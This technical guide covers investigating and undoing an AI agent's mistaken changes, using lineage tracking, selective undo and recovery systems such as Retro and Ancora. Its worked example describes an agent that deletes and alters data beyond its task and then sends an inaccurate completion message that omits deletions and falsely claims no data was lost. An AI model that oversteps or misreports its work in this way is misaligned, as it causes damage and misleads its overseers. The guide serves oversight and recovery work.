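What the agent wrote before an action is usually better evidence of its purpose than what it writes afterwards, because it had no sign yet that anything had gone wrong. Questions to the agent are more useful when somebody can check the answers. "List every file, table and setting you may have changed, with the call that changed it" gives an investigator places to look, while "Why did you do this?" mostly produces an explanation. The investigator should ask in a copy of the session that has no tools, so the agent can't change anything else.

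### Stop the agent and save the records

The company should stop the agent before questioning it. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going, and can make things worse by trying to fix the mistake. Pausing the harness is safer than closing the session, because closing it may delete evidence. For example, CoAgent clears its saved rows when a session commits, and YoloFS clears its journal when a session is rejected.

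Pausing the harness can leave scheduled jobs and background processes running, so the company should also look for any the agent started and revoke its credentials. After the customer merge, the bucket's shortened retention rule is still deleting files. Somebody should save a copy of the current rule and restore the old one immediately, even though the investigation has barely begun.

Next, the investigator should copy any records that might disappear, starting with the most urgent:

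| Record | When it may disappear |
|---|---|
| Running processes and anything held in memory | At the next restart |
| Earlier parts of the agent's conversation | When the harness next compacts it |
| Old row versions in Oracle's undo data | After about 15 minutes |
| A volume deleted at Railway, under its new rules | After 48 hours |
| Database events in Kafka | After a week |
| CloudTrail's event history | After 90 days |

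Most of these are default settings, so the company should check its own. If the harness keeps both the full and the compacted transcript, the investigator needs the full one. The investigator should also hash each copy.

### Build the timeline, then read the account

The investigator should start from the damage and work back, using the run and call numbers to build the joined timeline. It is better to do this before studying the agent's explanation, which could otherwise determine where the investigator looks. A search based on the agent's message about the customer merge would cover the customer table, the data folder and the mail service, but miss the storage bucket because it isn't in the message.

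With the timeline finished, the investigator can compare it with the message one claim at a time:

- **"I merged the duplicate customers."** The change stream shows 40 updated rows, but also 12 deletions that the message leaves out.
- **"Cleaned up the data folder."** Three exports are gone, and the command also rewrote config.yaml.
- **"Notified everyone affected."** This needs checking against the mail service's log and the list of customers whose rows changed. The agent contacted only 12 people.
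- **"No data was lost."** This is false unless somebody has another copy of the exports.

### Confirmed, inferred or unknown

Each change then needs a grade. A change is confirmed when a reliable record identifies the object and shows what happened to it. It is inferred when the evidence points to the change but no record shows it directly, and unknown when the evidence is missing or contradictory.

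Suppose the company had turned off file capture before the customer merge, and the request to send one of the 12 messages timed out. The grades might be:

| Change | Evidence | Grade | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dedupe.py edited | The harness logged the edit, and the file's hash matches | Confirmed | 1 |
| Three exports deleted | A colleague listed the folder's contents that morning, and it is now empty | Inferred | 3 |
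| config.yaml rewritten | It differs from the committed version, and its modification time falls during call 2 | Inferred | 1 |
| 40 rows updated, 12 deleted | Labelled events in the change stream | Confirmed | 52 |
| Retention rule cut | CloudTrail and AWS Config | Confirmed | 1 |
| 11 messages sent | The mail service's log | Confirmed | 11 |
| 1 message possibly sent | The request timed out, and the log has no entry | Unknown | 1 |
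| **Total** | | | **70** |

This gives 65 confirmed changes, 4 inferred and 1 unknown. The agent's report shouldn't be enough to confirm a change, even if the agent repeats it. A parent agent that repeats a sub-agent's report doesn't add independent evidence either. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them.

The investigator should grade the evidence for who made a change separately from the evidence that it happened. If the agent had shared a database account with the customer application and nobody had labelled the transaction, the change stream would still show all 52 row changes, but the investigator would have to infer from their timing that the agent made them.

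Any claim about whether a change can be reversed also needs its own grade, based on a test restore where possible. Lemkin's agent and Crane both wrongly ruled out recovery, though Crane had good reasons for believing it was impossible.

Unknown changes should stay on the list until somebody resolves them. The investigator can search the mail log again the next day or ask the customer whether the twelfth message arrived. Assuming that it was never sent could leave that customer with a false message and no correction.

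## Finding what was built on the agent's bad data

By the time the company restores the customer table, the nightly job has already copied 40 wrong statuses into a report and left out the 12 customers the agent deleted. Running the job again would correct the report, but somebody may have already used the old one to draw a sales chart or choose which customers to call. The company has to find everything that used the bad rows between the merge on Thursday afternoon and the repair.

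Data lineage is a record of which inputs each dataset, report or model came from. It resembles a provenance graph of processes and files, but its nodes are usually tables and the jobs that fill them.

### Datasets, columns and rows

| Level | Example of a link | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Customer table → report | Which reports used the customer table? |
| Column | Status column → number of active customers | Which figures depend on customers' statuses? |
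| Row | Customer 1042 → points total | Which figures include customer 1042? |

Row lineage would suit the customer merge best, but it takes a lot of storage. A single total may depend on every row in the table, so a system might have to save thousands of links for it. If a job only copies rows, the company can match the customer numbers instead of storing row lineage.

### Jobs, runs and datasets in OpenLineage

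OpenLineage is an open standard for sending lineage records from data tools to a central service. OpenLineage's *Object Model* defines its main terms:

- A **job** is a process that reads or writes datasets, such as a scheduled query.
- A **run** is one execution of a job and has its own identifier.
- A **dataset** is a discrete collection of data, usually a table, a stored file or a folder.

A run event reports a change in a run's state, such as "START", "COMPLETE" or "FAIL". It also gives the time and the inputs and outputs known so far. One event may list only some of the run's inputs and outputs, so OpenLineage's *The Run Cycle* advises combining all of a run's events. A job event lists a job's inputs and outputs without referring to a run. A dataset event describes a dataset by itself, which suits a database view (a saved query usable like a table).

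Run events are the most useful here because they show when a job ran. But a run that started at 15:30 and finished at 15:50 could have read the customer table before or after the merge at 15:38. If the database or file store numbers its versions, the event can record the version of the dataset that the run read, which shows whether the read came before or after the merge.

The central service may not keep everything it receives. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate with OpenLineage*, Google's lineage service doesn't support job or dataset events, and if a message has more than 1,500 column links, the service skips them all. Google Cloud's *OpenLineage mapping* adds that the service ignores column links that don't describe how the job transformed the data.

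### Getting column lineage from a query

Suppose another nightly job adds up the loyalty points of active customers:

```sql
SELECT SUM(points) AS active_points
FROM customers
WHERE status = 'active';
```

OpenLineage's *Column-Level Lineage* explains how its software analyses such queries in Spark, a system for processing large datasets. Spark first turns the query into a plan, which is a tree of operations such as reading, filtering and adding. The software then works through the plan:

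1. It lists the output column, "active_points", and the input columns.
2. It notes which values each expression uses, so it links "active_points" to "points".
3. It links any column used to filter, join, group or sort the data to every output column. Here, that column is "status".
4. It follows the links from each output back to the original tables.

The total depends directly on "points" because it is calculated from those values. It depends indirectly on "status" because the statuses determine which points count but aren't part of the sum. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* has labels for both kinds of dependency, such as "AGGREGATION" for a sum and "FILTER" for a condition.

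By default, the Spark software repeats every indirect link for each output column. A query with 200 output columns that filters and sorts on 8 others would produce 200 direct links and 1,600 indirect ones, which is over Google's limit. A setting that lists the indirect links only once avoids this.

When Spark sends a query to another database, such as the one that holds the customer table, the software reads only the query's text. It records the names of the tables and columns but not how the query used them.

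### Searching forwards from the merge

The search for affected data works like a forward query on a provenance graph:

1. Put each changed object on a list, with the changed columns and the time of the change.
2. Take an object from the list and find every run that may have read it after the change and before the repair.
3. For each output of those runs, check whether it depended on a changed column, directly or indirectly. If it didn't, stop following that path.
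4. If it did, add the output to the list, with its affected columns and the time the run wrote it. If the lineage is too coarse to tell, add the output anyway and mark it "possible".
5. Continue until there are no new objects to check.

The table shows the results for the 40 changed statuses and omits the 12 deletions. Suppose some of the 40 customers had been active and others on trials.

| Output | How it was made | Wrong? | Dataset-level search | Column-level search |
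|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's forecast | Read the statuses at 14:00 | No | Excluded | Excluded |
| Customer report | Copied the customer table overnight | Yes | Found | Found |
| Sales chart | Counted the statuses in the report | Yes | Found | Found |
| Points total | Added up active customers' points | Yes | Found | Found |
| Phone list | Copied customers' phone numbers | No | Found | Excluded |
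| Price list | Copied prices from the product table | No | Found | Excluded |
| Call sheet | An employee's script picked out trial customers | Yes | Missed | Missed |

The dataset-level search finds five outputs, of which three are wrong, so its precision is 60%. The column-level search finds only those three. Both miss the call sheet because the script doesn't send lineage events, so each has a recall of 75%.

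The price list appears in the dataset-level results because one job produces both the phone list and the price list. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain in *Toward More Precise Lineage* that OpenLineage normally assumes every input of a job feeds every output. With two inputs and two outputs, this assumption produces four links, only two of which are real.

Column lineage can also report too much. If the job sorted the phone list by status, the search would flag the list even though every phone number was correct. Ignoring indirect links would avoid this mistake, but the search would then miss the points total.

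The 12 deletions are harder to narrow down, because deleting a row removes a value from every column. A column-level search for the deletions correctly finds the phone list, which lacks 12 customers' numbers, but still excludes the price list.

To find outputs such as the call sheet, the company needs to know who read the customer table. If it had turned on query logging, it could list every account that read the table after 15:38 and look for reads with no matching lineage event. The database's change stream wouldn't help because it contains only writes.

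Some gaps come from the OpenLineage standard. Obuchowski and colleagues note that it has had no way to record data that one job passes to another in memory. They propose an optional field, or facet, that lists the exact links between datasets, columns and jobs. OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet* describes the dataset version of this facet, but lineage tools can't send it until they are updated.

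### Deleting results and rederiving some of them

Rerunning a job is usually the simplest way to correct its output. For large derived tables, the delete-and-rederive method introduced in *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) recalculates only the affected part. It removes every result that depended on the bad data, then restores those that can still be derived from the remaining data.

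Suppose the company has a do-not-call list with two rules. The first adds any customer whose status is "merged" or who has opted out of calls. The second adds anyone who lives with somebody on the list.

The 40 wrong statuses put 40 customers on the list, along with 5 people who live with them. Of the 40, 3 had also opted out, and one of the 5 lives with one of those 3. Nobody else in the group has another reason to be on the list. After the company restores the statuses, the method has three steps:

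1. **Delete.** Remove all 45 customers.
2. **Rederive.** Check each of them against the repaired data. The 3 who opted out go back on the list.
3. **Insert.** Apply the rules to the customers who went back. This adds the person who lives with one of them.

The list keeps 4 of the 45 customers and loses the other 41.

Gupta and colleagues also describe a faster method that counts the reasons for each result and removes the result when the count reaches zero. It can fail when results support each other. Suppose Ana is on the list because her status is "merged", and Ben is on it because he lives with Ana. Living with Ben then gives Ana a second reason to be on the list. Correcting her status reduces her count from 2 to 1, so both stay on the list, each as the only reason for the other. Delete-and-rederive removes both and puts neither back, because neither has a reason that doesn't depend on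 the other.

The rederive step can be slow. *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) gives an example where calculating the results takes about n steps but checking the deleted ones takes about n². For 10,000 records, that is about 10,000 steps to calculate and 100 million to check. The paper also combines the method with counting. The combined method was usually much faster and still handled results that support each other.

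Delete-and-rederive needs exact rules, such as a database query. A model-written summary doesn't follow such rules, because running the model again may produce different text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, call delete-and-rederive a precedent for repairing agents' work, but warn that agents can create dependencies that aren't in their plans. They suggest combining the planned dependencies with a record of what the agent read, and checking more of its work where the effects are uncertain.

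### Copies that lineage tools often miss

| Copy | Why the search may miss it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | A separate program copies rows into it | Index the 52 customers again and search for a few of them |
| Cache | It saves query results without sending lineage events | Clear it after the repair, because clearing it earlier lets it refill with bad data |
| Exported file | Lineage stops when somebody downloads the file | Use download logs to find the recipients and send them a corrected file |
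| Training set | The lineage may stop at the file and not include the model trained on it | Correct the file, then retrain the model or record that it used bad data |
| Agent's memory | The agent writes its own notes | Remove the bad notes or restore an earlier version |

### The agent's own memory

The agent may have saved a note such as "Customers 1042 and 1043 are the same person." Restoring the customer table doesn't change the note, so the agent could merge the two customers again on its next run.

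To make rollback possible, *ChronoMem* takes a snapshot of the agent's whole memory whenever the agent saves something.

A user can request a rollback in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the duplicate customers". The system searches short descriptions of the versions by keyword and meaning, and a second model reorders the best matches. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, the top result was correct only 20.5% of the time. On another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, the paper reports both 33.4% and 39.4%.

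The researchers also tested whether agents could answer questions as if the later parts of a conversation had never happened. The ranges cover three small models:

| Method | LoCoMo (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) | MemoryAgentBench (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later information | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Do the same, but include the full history | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
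| Retrieve relevant memories | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

ChronoMem did best throughout, though its scores are low, probably in part because it often restored the wrong version. An investigator can avoid that problem if the harness logs the memory's version number at the start of each run. ChronoMem can then use that number to restore the version from just before run 412.

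Restoring the whole memory to an earlier version loses anything useful added since, just as restoring a database backup does. ChronoMem also deletes the later versions, so the investigator should copy them before the rollback. It updates any separate search index only after the rollback, and that update may fail, so the agent might still find the bad note there.

If only one note is wrong, it is better to remove that note and anything based on it. This gets harder when a memory system merges notes into summaries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how to use it. If a summary also loses the links to its source notes, the forward search can't continue past it. The paper recommends recording the identifiers and hashes of the source notes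 at every merge.

### What a rollback can leave behind

Restoring an agent's files and removing the abandoned steps from its prompt may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the harness can later reload those steps from the session history and that unfinished memory writes may also survive.

The server that runs the model can keep traces too. To save time, it keeps a KV cache, which stores calculations for text the model has already read. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem occurs only if the server session continues after the rollback, so starting a new session should avoid it. If a provider doesn't show what is in its cache, the harness can resend the whole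 prompt without using the server's saved state.

Shah and Kathrotia also built a logging system that records each movement of information between an agent's prompt, history, memory and environment. They tested it on 120 simulated runs with deliberate faults, including incomplete rollbacks. The full records showed which step caused the fault in 98.3% of runs, compared with 48.3% without the lineage links and 16.7% with only a log of tool calls. They designed both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace.

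A correction can also fail to reach a plan the agent has already saved. Liu and colleagues give the example of a building that gets a new operator. The agent's memory has the new name, but a saved plan still sends a notice to the old operator. The studies they reviewed hadn't tested whether correcting a memory also corrects such plans. After the customer merge, the company should therefore cancel any messages or jobs the agent has scheduled and have it replan them from the repaired table.

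## Reversing selected changes without losing later work

The company has stopped the agent, listed its 70 changes and found the reports built on them. It still has to undo the changes, and people have kept working in the same table and folders since Thursday.

*Baseline* (2025), a paper on data versioning, defines selective undo as producing the state that would exist if one operation had never happened but all the later ones had. This gets difficult when later work relied on the mistake. Suppose a colleague saw the status "merged" on customer 1042, assumed customers 1042 and 1043 were the same person, and copied 1043's phone number into 1042's row. The colleague wouldn't have copied the number without the merge, so it isn't obvious whether undoing the merge should also remove it.

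### Five steps

A repair program can work through the changes like this:

1. **Select the changes.** Take the log entries for run 412 and decide which to reverse. Some of the merges may have been correct, but suppose the company decides to undo them all.
2. **Compare each object with its after-image.** If they differ, a person should look at the object before anyone restores it.
3. **Put the inverses in order,** so that each one finds what it needs already in place.
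4. **Apply them as new logged actions.** The repair gets its own run number and saves its own before-images, so the company can undo the repair if it turns out to be wrong.
5. **Verify the result.** Check that the agent's changes are gone and that everybody else's work is still there.

For database rows, the guarded inverse SQL compares and changes the row in a single statement. Files and cloud settings often have no equivalent, so somebody could save a file between the program checking it and replacing it. Pausing other users' changes for a few seconds avoids this. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (Felemban, Javed and colleagues, 2018) describes a database recovery system that similarly holds up other transactions while it works out the damage.

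### Restoring a file that somebody has edited

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. They tried each method on four small files in four situations, which gave 48 results:

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later edit kept, 4 of 4 |
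| Later edit to the same line | Later edit lost, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |
| Saving a copy beforehand failed | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit withheld, 4 of 4 |

A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. The same idea works for the columns of a database row. Let *b* be the value before the agent's change, *a* the value just after it and *c* the current value. If c = a, the program writes *b*. Otherwise, it keeps *c*. For customer 1042, this gives:

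| Column | Before (b) | After the agent (a) | Now (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | trial | merged | merged | trial |
| Phone | None | None | 555-0199 | 555-0199 |

The rule matches the one in *Baseline*, where undoing a write has no effect if somebody has written to the same place since. But here the result is wrong, because the phone number belongs to customer 1043. The program can't determine why the colleague added the number, so it should suggest the merged row and let a person decide.

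### When the starting state is the wrong target

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo methods in Git and SQLite, with two examples of each case. In one case, an agent made a commit and a colleague then made another. The usual command for going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. When the researchers added a check that the agent's commit was still the latest, the program left both commits in place.

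An agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased the row, and the database then matched its starting state. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

An undo can also fail to restore the starting state even when nobody has done any later work, as with the unfinished Git merge and the leftover internal table in SQLite. In another case, a user had staged a version of a file for Git's next commit and then kept editing the file. The agent unstaged it, and the undo then staged the newer version instead of the one the user had chosen. Someone has to check whether differences like these are harmless.

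A guarded SQL update did better. It restored the row the agent had changed when somebody had later edited a different row, and it changed nothing when somebody had edited the same row. In all these tests, the later edits were finished before recovery began, so the tests didn't cover edits made during recovery.

### Changes that depend on the agent's changes

Felemban and colleagues give an exact definition of dependence between transactions. Let W₁ be the rows that transaction 1 wrote, R₂ the rows that a later transaction 2 read, and V the rows that other transactions overwrote in between. Transaction 2 depends on transaction 1 if

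(W₁ − V) ∩ R₂ ≠ ∅

Transaction 2 read at least one row that still had transaction 1's value. If a colleague had corrected all of the agent's rows before the nightly report ran, the report wouldn't depend on the merge.

Some dependencies should block a reversal. Suppose an agent creates a customer record by mistake and the sales team then adds an order for that customer. Deleting the record would leave the order without a customer. A foreign key can prevent this within a single database, but the order might be in a different system.

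Chang and Geng (2026) describe a more general safeguard in *Mnemosyne*, a system that checks actions proposed by AI models before committing them. It rejects a compensation if records still in effect depend on the one it would cancel. In their example, a company refunds part of an order and cancels its reservation, although items that have already shipped still depend on that reservation. Mnemosyne would also reject deletion of the mistaken customer until somebody cancelled the order or moved it to another customer.

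A compensation in Mnemosyne is a new log entry, as in event sourcing. The system computes the current state without cancelled entries, so later checks don't rely on them. It also rejects a repair that hides the evidence of a problem without fixing it, such as one that deletes a failing test.

Chang and Geng ran four cases on Temporal, a widely used workflow engine, with ordinary checks on the format and order of requests. Temporal committed one valid repair and three harmful actions, including a compensation that broke a dependency. With Mnemosyne's checks added, it committed only the valid repair. They chose these cases to show what ordinary checks miss. Mnemosyne can enforce only declared dependencies. Its checks reduced throughput by 5% to 7% in a separate test.

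Dependencies also affect the order of the repair. A common rule is to undo the latest call first, as RAC does. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses this rule in a system that waits for each call to finish before it starts the next. But the rule doesn't account for other programs that run during the repair. In the customer merge, the agent edited dedupe.py first, so under this rule the company would restore that script last. If a scheduled job ran the agent's version after the company had restored the customers, it could merge them again, so the company should restore the script before the customer rows.

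### Retro: rerunning legitimate work

Comparing objects with their after-images protects later work, but it doesn't correct work that relied on the mistake. Retro, a recovery system for Linux, corrects such work by rerunning the affected programs. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, and Kim (2014) gives a fuller account in the thesis *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*.

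Retro records an action history graph. As in other provenance graphs, the nodes include files and processes. But Retro also saves regular checkpoints of the files, along with each action's arguments and results, so it can rerun an action and check whether the outcome changes.

In Kim's example, an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Once somebody has identified Eve's change, Retro repairs the computer as follows:

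1. It restores the password file from a checkpoint made before the attack.
2. It replaces Eve's write with one that writes nothing.
3. It reruns the command that added Alice, because that command read the file after Eve had changed it.
4. It repeats the login program's search for Alice's entry. The result is the same as before, so Retro leaves the rest of her login alone.

Kim calls the comparison in step 4 a predicate. It relies on refinement, which means recording the same event at several levels of detail. At the coarsest level, the login program read the password file, which has changed, but a finer level shows that the program called a function to look up one user, and that function's result hasn't changed. Rerunning the whole login would have involved Alice's own computer, because the two machines would have had to agree on new encryption keys.

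These comparisons can make a repair much smaller. In a test where an attacker changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair 1 process, 2 function calls and 4 files. Without the comparisons, it would have repaired 430 processes, 20 function calls and 274 files. The comparisons made no difference when an attacker replaced the login program, because every later login really had depended on it.

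Even ordinary programs don't always give the same result twice. When Retro removed Eve's account and reran the command that added Alice, the command gave Alice a different user number. Retro would then have had to rerun everything Alice had done, so Kim made it try the original number first.

### How much help Retro needed

Kim tested Retro on ten attacks. Two came from real attackers who had broken into a decoy computer, two were especially difficult attacks that the researchers designed, and six came from tests of an earlier system called Taser. Retro repaired all ten without missing any damage or undoing legitimate work, but some of the repairs needed a person:

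| What the user had to do | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | An attacker deleted a user's files |
| Confirm that Retro could ignore a conflict | 3 | Eve's login no longer worked |
| Redo some work by hand | 2 | People had logged in through a tampered program |

These figures are from Kim's detailed results. The thesis's summary instead gives six, two and two.

When a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro emails the user the differences. It can't take back data that has left the computer, so it asks the user whether to ignore the difference, resend the data or deal with it manually.

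Retro's recording slowed the server of a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Using a spare processor core removed nearly all of that slowdown. The heaviest workloads ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB of logs a day. Repair time depended mostly on how much the attack had affected, so small repairs could be quick. One took 0.3 seconds, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

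Retro needs a restart before each repair, and the prototype couldn't repair a computer while people were using it. The prototype also couldn't undo an earlier repair.

### Ancora: replaying everything except the attack

Retro's graph is prone to dependency explosion on a busy web server. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) designed *ANCORA* to separate the requests first. When somebody identifies a malicious request, Ancora finds and removes its effects in four steps:

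1. **Isolate the request.** Ancora adds a marker to the system-call log whenever the server starts a request or switches between requests. The markers show which system calls belong to the malicious one.
2. **Trace its files.** Ancora follows every process that the request started, and lists the files those processes changed.
3. **Find its database changes.** A request normally has a database connection to itself while it is using it, and the database gives each connection its own worker. The connection and the times of use therefore identify the request's SQL.
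4. **Restore and replay.** Ancora restores the database from a snapshot, then runs all the legitimate SQL since then in its original order. For users' files, it restores an earlier copy and repeats the legitimate writes.

Step 3 could help a company whose agent shared an account with the customer application and didn't label its transactions. The company would need to have been logging system calls and SQL statements at the time. The method fails if a proxy between the application and the database hides which connection each request used.

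Peng and colleagues tested Ancora on ten web applications and 20 known vulnerabilities, with up to 150 simultaneous connections. It was 99.9% accurate. At worst, responses took 19.8% longer and the server handled 17.8% fewer requests per second. Ancora stored an average of 580 KiB per request, which would be about 59 GB a day for a site with 100,000 daily requests. Recovery took an average of 9 seconds for 1,000 database operations and just under 4 seconds for 100 files.

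In one test, an attack made two database changes and created one malicious file, while other users made thousands of legitimate changes. Ancora found exactly those three changes. Sanare, an earlier system based on machine learning, wrongly marked 13 legitimate database changes as malicious and missed the file.

The 99.9% measures whether Ancora matched each request with exactly the right operations, not whether the replayed work was correct. Suppose a nightly program counts 489 customers after the agent's merge and then runs "UPDATE dashboard SET customers = 489". Ancora would treat this as legitimate SQL and write 489 again, whatever the repaired table contained. Retro would rerun the program and get the right number.

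Replaying can also create new conflicts. If Ancora replayed the sign-up without the agent's deletions, the new customer's email address would already be in use, so the database would reject the new account. Undoing selected rows at least leaves that account in place while somebody resolves the conflict.

### If another agent used the bad data

The repair program can undo run 412 by writing back the saved values, without running the model again. This is also better than asking a model to recreate them. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested both approaches on an agent whose prompt had changed. Restoring the saved prompt brought back the agent's original behaviour. When the researchers hid the old prompt and had a model write three replacements, none of the replacements restored that behaviour.

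Rerunning is a problem when a different agent relied on the bad data. Suppose run 415 read the customer table on Friday morning and drafted messages to customers on a trial, but left some out because their status was "merged". Retro would run the agent again on the repaired table.

But the second run might differ for other reasons. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even on its most predictable setting, because the way the provider groups requests can cause tiny rounding differences. Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer either, according to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). If a rerun worded a message differently for a customer whose status had never changed, the company would have no reason to prefer the new version.

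Retro's comparisons are therefore even more useful for agents than for ordinary programs. If the repaired data gives a model the same input as before, the harness should keep the recorded response and not call the model again. The replay system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reuses a response only if the request's content and position in the run both match. Nakajima's ActiveGraph has a strict mode that stops at the first event that differs from the recording.

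More detailed logging also helps. If the harness logs only that run 415 read the customer table, repairing any row in that table will make the whole run look affected. Logging each query and its result lets the company skip the steps whose query results haven't changed.

Once an input has changed, the recorded response no longer fits, and the agent has to decide again. It may request data that the first run didn't, so the recorded tool results may not be enough. The company should run the agent in a test environment where it can't contact anybody, and have a person compare the new drafts with the old ones. If the agent has already sent the old drafts, this comparison shows who needs a correction.

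### Repairing the customer merge

Suppose the company kept copies of the files and old rows, and nobody has changed the files or the bucket's settings since. It makes the repairs in this order:

| Repair | Restored | Needs a decision | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the retention rule back to 90 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore dedupe.py, config.yaml and the three exports | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinsert the deleted customers | 11 | 1 | 0 |
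| Restore the merged customers' statuses | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Send corrections | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | **55** | **3** | **12** |

If nobody restored **the retention rule** when the company stopped the agent, the company restores it first, because the bucket is still deleting files early. It can recover files already deleted only from other copies, such as old versions in the bucket or a backup.

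The program restores the files before the rows, so no job can run the agent's version of dedupe.py on the repaired table. Before restoring each export, the program checks that nobody has created a new file with the same name. Somebody also has to restart any server that loaded the agent's config.yaml.

**The rows that need a decision** are the two that the colleague edited and the one whose email address is in use. For the first two, an employee should ask why the colleague made the edits. For the third, the employee should check whether the new customer is the old one, who may have signed up again after finding the account gone. If so, the company can move the old points and order history to the new account. Otherwise, one of the two customers needs a different email address.

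The company sends corrections to customers last, after it has rerun the affected reports and knows what it can truthfully tell each customer. A customer whose row still needs a decision shouldn't be told that everything is back to normal. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. Each correction should therefore have its own log entry and idempotency key.

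The company should also confirm that each original message went out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) treats compensating for an action with an unknown outcome as an error, even if the result happens to be right. Here, the company could end up apologising to a customer for a message that never arrived.

Finally, somebody has to verify the repair. Suppose the table had 500 customers before the merge. The agent deleted 12, one new customer signed up, and the program reinserted 11:

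500 − 12 + 1 + 11 = 500

The total is the same as before, but one old customer is still missing. Checking each customer number in the before-images against the table would reveal the missing row. Comparing the table with the change stream since Thursday would show whether the colleague's edits and the new customer's account have survived.
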